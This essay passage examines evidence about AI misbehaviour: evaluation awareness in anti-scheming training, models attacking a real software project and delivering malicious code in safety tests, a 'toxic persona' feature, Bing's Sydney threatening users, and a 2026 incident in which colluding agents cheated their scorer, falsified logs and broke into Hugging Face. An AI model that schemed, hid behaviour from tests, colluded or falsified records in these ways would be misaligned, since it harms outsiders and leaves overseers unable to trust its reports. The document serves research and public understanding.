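All of this evidence comes from tests, and it is harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that someone may be testing it. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an attempt to deal with the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, worked with OpenAI to train o3 and o4-mini not to deceive people or secretly break rules. The training used simple cases in which the model could finish a task only by secretly breaking a rule. The researchers then tested the models in 26 quite different settings.

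Covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Over the same training, o3 roughly doubled how often it wrote that it was being tested for honesty or alignment, to about 5%. That increase of two or three percentage points cannot explain a fall of more than twelve unless o3 often suspected a test without writing so. Hobbhahn thought awareness of being tested accounted for some of the improvement but very probably not all of it. The models usually cited the rule against covert action as their reason for behaving well, although they occasionally cited it and lied anyway. In another OpenAI model, awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during training that included no safety training, so developers can expect it to increase even if they never train a model to be honest.

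By 2026 this had become a serious obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, investigated a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with simulated tools so it could do no harm. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

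When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, under the same conditions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. In training it had evidently learned to give the right answer, but not to act on it during a long task. The institute suggested that alignment training may carry over less well to such tasks, though it could not confirm this without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model.

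The institute also ran several models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, all newer Anthropic models. But Mythos 5 suspected a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer models suspected one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the newer models' lower rates came from better behaviour and how much from being better at recognising this kind of test.

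The models' stated reasons help a little. When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Awareness of being tested can also raise attack rates, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be more willing to attack. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

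The best evidence of good behaviour comes from tests that models struggle to recognise as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. Writing about three of these models, UK AISI cautioned that its method might miss sabotage by a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success. Concealment therefore remains possible, though nothing in the results suggests it.

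### Looking for the character inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first fine-tuned the model on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, which made it malicious in general. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

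To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, or features. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 most promising, and tested the effect of strengthening each one. Ten strongly affected misbehaviour. The most powerful was one they called the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the corrupted models behave better.

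The ordinary GPT-4o had been through OpenAI's safety training and did not behave maliciously, but it still contained a toxic character that the researchers could bring out. If Sydney was a character of this kind, RLHF could have made it very unlikely to appear without deleting it from the model. This isn't necessarily sinister, since a model that can write a convincing villain must represent villains somehow. Wang and colleagues also found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the malice in a model they had corrupted with insecure code. This supports Karnofsky's guess that Sydney might have been easy to fix, but a narrow set of bad examples had also been enough to bring the malice out.

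The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before the model's answers showed anything wrong, so developers could use it as an early warning. A similar check on Bing Chat before and after retraining might have shown whether Sydney had become less active inside the model or had only stopped appearing in its replies. Outsiders could not run that check because Microsoft and OpenAI never released the model's weights.

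## Whether the public failure helped or hurt safety

Microsoft and OpenAI had warnings about Sydney before its public launch, which went ahead anyway. Microsoft imposed turn limits ten days after the launch, when newspapers were already printing Sydney's conversations. Publicity apparently achieved something that private warnings had not, but less than the people who gave those warnings had asked for, and it also had drawbacks.

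### The private warnings

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user posting as Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. When the user told the chatbot that they wanted to report it, it replied that this was useless because no one would listen, and called the user "irrelevant and doomed". It also wrote runs of nearly identical sentences, as Sydney did in February. The post was public, but it drew wide attention only after Roose's column, when Fortune reported on the early complaints from India.

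Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and that the results had informed its work on the new Bing. Nobody has shown that a manager who could have delayed the launch ever read Gupta's post.

OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft a more direct warning early in 2023, saying that the model needed more training. Microsoft "forged ahead anyway", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI knew the model better than anyone, but it was also a competitor. The two companies' salespeople sometimes approached the same customers, and a delay to Bing Chat would have left ChatGPT with less competition. Microsoft's managers could easily have mistaken good technical advice for a competitive tactic, though no one has reported that they did.

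### The tests in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

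Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the allegation little weight because it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, it relied on what some employees believed, and Microsoft denied it.

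Later accounts support Kokotajlo. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published an account from its reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. According to Windows Central's summary, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and an independent OpenAI director heard about this from an employee after a board meeting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's work, Altman had also told the directors that the safety board had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

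In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the Indian release at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). These accounts agree, which makes it likely that Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without approval, though they may all come from the same few people at OpenAI.

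It is less clear which model Gupta was talking to, since Microsoft had used more than one in its tests. If it was an older model, the hostile character existed before the chatbot ran on GPT-4. The character might then have come from the prompt or the sample dialogues, which Microsoft could have reused across models.

The Indian test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. By then Bing Chat had been public for nine months. Altman returned within days, and new members joined the board.

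Former employees who knew of the test had good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million. After the news site Vox wrote about the clauses, OpenAI said it would drop them.

### What the publicity changed

Microsoft had already limited the length of conversations by 18 February 2023, when Mollman (2023) wrote about the companies' efforts to reassure the public. But the private warnings were harder to act on than the press coverage, because more training would have delayed a launch that Microsoft was rushing, whereas a turn limit was easy to add. Publicity led Microsoft to make a quick fix, but there is no sign that it would have led the company to delay the launch.

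Some observers hoped for a larger effect on the law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in an essay that transformative technologies "require new rules of the road". The Decoder quoted him and suggested that the Bing launch might help governments write those rules sooner. Otherwise, it suggested, Bing would become Microsoft's second embarrassing chatbot after Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 when users got it to make racist statements. Tay's failure was just as public, but Microsoft still launched Sydney seven years later.

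Calls for regulation did follow. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that Sydney was the type of system he expected to "become existentially dangerous". In July 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation when he asked the US Senate for stronger regulation.

Leahy and Russell held their views before Sydney. Leahy was already running a company devoted to the problem, and Russell had been warning about uncontrolled AI for years. Sydney gave Russell an example that a senator could understand without technical knowledge. It is much harder to show that the example changed what the Senate did. By July, ChatGPT had well over 100 million users and OpenAI had released the finished GPT-4, and either would have been reason enough for lawmakers to hold hearings. A witness's use of the story is far from enough to credit Sydney with a change in the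 law. Better evidence would be a rule whose sponsors defended it by citing Sydney.

### Gwern's case against warning shots

By August 2024 Gwern had concluded that Sydney showed why there would be no warning shots. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* he argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Many people say they will worry about deceptive AI once they see a warning shot. Gwern thinks they are only promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them, and that they rarely say what that would be.

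Gwern also thought a warning shot was bound to look unimpressive. If an event did serious harm, people would call it a disaster, so a warning shot has to be a failure that hurt nobody. An AI that tries to manipulate someone and fails will look clumsy or even adorable. He compared it to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. Adults find this funny because nearly all children grow up to be decent people. Parents who had reason to doubt that their child would grow up decent might find it chilling, and we have no comparable assurance that AI will turn out well.

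People can also draw opposite lessons from a near miss. Commanders almost ordered a nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. Some people conclude that the world was lucky, and others that the danger was exaggerated, because no city was destroyed. Gwern expects organisations to prefer the second conclusion, since it lets them carry on. When people come to accept a fault because nothing bad has followed from it, this is called the "normalization of deviance". After a plane crash or an explosion at a steel plant, investigators usually find many earlier warnings that people had grown used to.

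Gwern thought the same thing had happened with Sydney. Parakhin treated its behaviour as a bug to patch, and the patches fixed nothing fundamental. Meanwhile, people set Sydney's words to music and made memes about it, which turned its threats into a joke and made them harder to cite as a sign of danger. On 6 August 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

Gwern is right about the jokes, but he overstates the conclusion. Microsoft restricted the chatbot within days, and Russell took the story to the Senate, so some people did treat it as a warning. The accident reports are also a biased sample. Disasters tend to happen where people ignored warnings, and investigators don't write accident reports about disasters that were prevented because an organisation heeded a near miss. Aviation offers a good example of warnings that work. Pilots in the United States can report near misses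 in confidence to a NASA programme, which passes on the hazards it finds so that others can correct them before anyone is hurt.

His point about conclusions is stronger, and probability makes it more exact. After an event, a person should multiply their odds that AI is dangerous by the chance of the event if AI is dangerous, divided by its chance if AI is not. Suppose someone starts at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and thinks a chatbot like Sydney was 90% likely if AI will be hard to control and 60% likely if Microsoft was merely careless. Their odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to 1:6, or about 14%. A second person also starts at 10% and agrees on the 90%, but thinks carelessness would have produced Sydney only 10% of the time. Their odds rise ninefold to 1:1, or 50%.

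Two people can read the same screenshots, reason correctly, and still disagree about how easily carelessness produces a chatbot like Sydney. The answer depends on how Microsoft trained Sydney, which the company never explained. A fuller account would have made the warning more useful to both people.

People can escape the circular definition by agreeing in advance what result would make them stop, and by giving someone the power to stop them. The joint safety board should have been able to do this. If Kokotajlo is right, the board received reports of strange behaviour beforehand and still let the launch go ahead. His account supports Gwern's pessimism about companies in a hurry, but in the aviation example people do act on warnings. Gwern's argument shows only that warnings do not work by themselves, not that they cannot work.

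### Sydney in later training data

In February 2023 Gwern predicted that later models would learn about Sydney from articles and posts about it. On 2 August 2024 the Twitter user xlr8harder showed that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model could write as Sydney, and posted a rant it had produced about Roose. Gwern was not surprised, because Meta had been collecting huge amounts of text, the model was big enough to memorise a lot of it, and no later training had hidden the character. He expected Llama 4 to learn even more about Sydney, because it would also be trained on images, and much of what Sydney wrote survives only in screenshots.

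This is good evidence that Sydney had entered the training data, but weak evidence of danger, because a base model can imitate almost anyone who appears often enough in its training data. Gwern also mentioned reports of manipulative or threatening replies from Claude 3 Opus and from Microsoft Copilot, the new name for Bing Chat. Copilot is a poor example because its creative mode apparently still ran the original Prometheus model until August 2024, so its behavior need not have come from web text about Sydney. Microsoft also said that users had got the Copilot replies by deliberately bypassing its filters.

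He was less sure about ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers were using more and more machine-written text, which might crowd out old web pages. He guessed that these models contained a strong Sydney that was hard to bring out. Users might need so much prompting to reach it that everyone would accuse them of creating it themselves, which makes the guess very difficult to test.

Milička and Bednářová (2026) studied the subject more systematically in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*. They asked 12 models to write long fairy tales about pairs of animals, most of them with a hidden message about AI or human relationships. Each model wrote some tales with no system prompt, some with the original Bing prompt, and some with only the words "You are Sydney". The Bing prompt shows how Microsoft's old instructions affect a newer model, and the short prompt shows what a model has learned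 about Sydney from its training data. Combining the 12 models, three prompt conditions, six topics and 21 animal pairs gave 4,536 tales, or about six million words.

Some models resisted the role. Under the original Bing prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of its 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the story anyway. When told only that it was Sydney, it produced strings of short parallel sentences much like the original's. Milička and Bednářová think Sydney's repetition probably came from a badly set sampling method, the procedure for picking each next word. Gwern had blamed the lack of RLHF. Newer models do not have the sampling fault, so Claude may have copied the habit from examples of Sydney's writing. But the evidence is a single example, which Milička and Bednářová did not compare with Claude's ordinary fables, and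 short parallel sentences are common in children's stories.

The corpus does not measure whether models play Sydney without being asked, or whether a model playing Sydney becomes hostile. A fairy tale for a child is unlikely to contain threats anyway. Milička and Bednářová also leave open whether either version of Sydney acts more independently than a model's default character, and whether the choice of character matters more than the choice of model.

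Training that included stories of well-behaved AIs made Anthropic's model blackmail people less, so stories about Sydney might make a model behave worse. Nobody has measured how large that effect is. Developers could filter such stories out of the training data or add stories of well-behaved AIs, but they can only do that for failures they know about, so the risk is a poor argument for keeping failures secret.

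### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sydney had only threatened this kind of attack. Cotra, who now works at the testing organisation METR, investigated the incident with colleagues from METR and Redwood Research, and described it in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a series of hacking exercises. The people who designed the exercises estimated that roughly 30 to 40% were impossible, and training had taught the agents to keep trying. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They sent about 70,000 messages and spent days working together on ways to cheat and hide it from the program that scored them. Some put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. The attack on Hugging Face came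 out of this effort.

Cotra said that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents were skilled enough to carry out a long and difficult plan, but they did not try to hide it from people. She expects later agents to take human observers into account, and perhaps to tamper with records or reason in a form that nobody can read. People outside the company where a much worse failure happened might then never learn of it. Some of these agents had already falsified the record of their actions, in at least 96 of the transcripts her team examined. The investigators could tell because the agents had described the trick in their written reasoning.

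The attack was neither clumsy nor harmless, so it does not fit Gwern's description of a failure that people laugh off. OpenAI responded more openly than Microsoft had in 2023, publishing its own report and letting outside investigators in. But it then locked the model away, and according to the Dwarkesh Podcast even its own researchers could no longer use it. Cotra thought this was an understandable reaction to legal and public pressure, but a loss to science, because researchers could have learned a lot from the model under tighter security. She also described strong pressure to stop testing models for hacking ability, which would hide the ability without removing it. Some people she had talked to in Washington wanted to punish the model, but she thought punishing agents for failing at impossible tasks was a large part of what had caused the attack.

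Britain's AI Security Institute investigated Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project, but could not tell whether newer models behaved better or only recognised tests more often. Cotra worries that companies will unintentionally select for hidden faults. If a developer withdraws a model that misbehaved and tries a slightly different training method, the next model may have the same fault but not show it. Public anger adds to the pressure because it falls only on failures that people can see. Sydney's threats embarrassed Microsoft because anyone could read them, but a company would not face that embarrassment if its model quietly falsified its logs.

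She would like developers to remove the training tasks that reward cheating, to publish how they choose those tasks, and to let outside experts check. METR has begun sending staff to work inside AI companies, where they investigate incidents and try to get bad behaviour past the companies' monitoring. It cannot require any of this, and can work only inside companies that agree to it.
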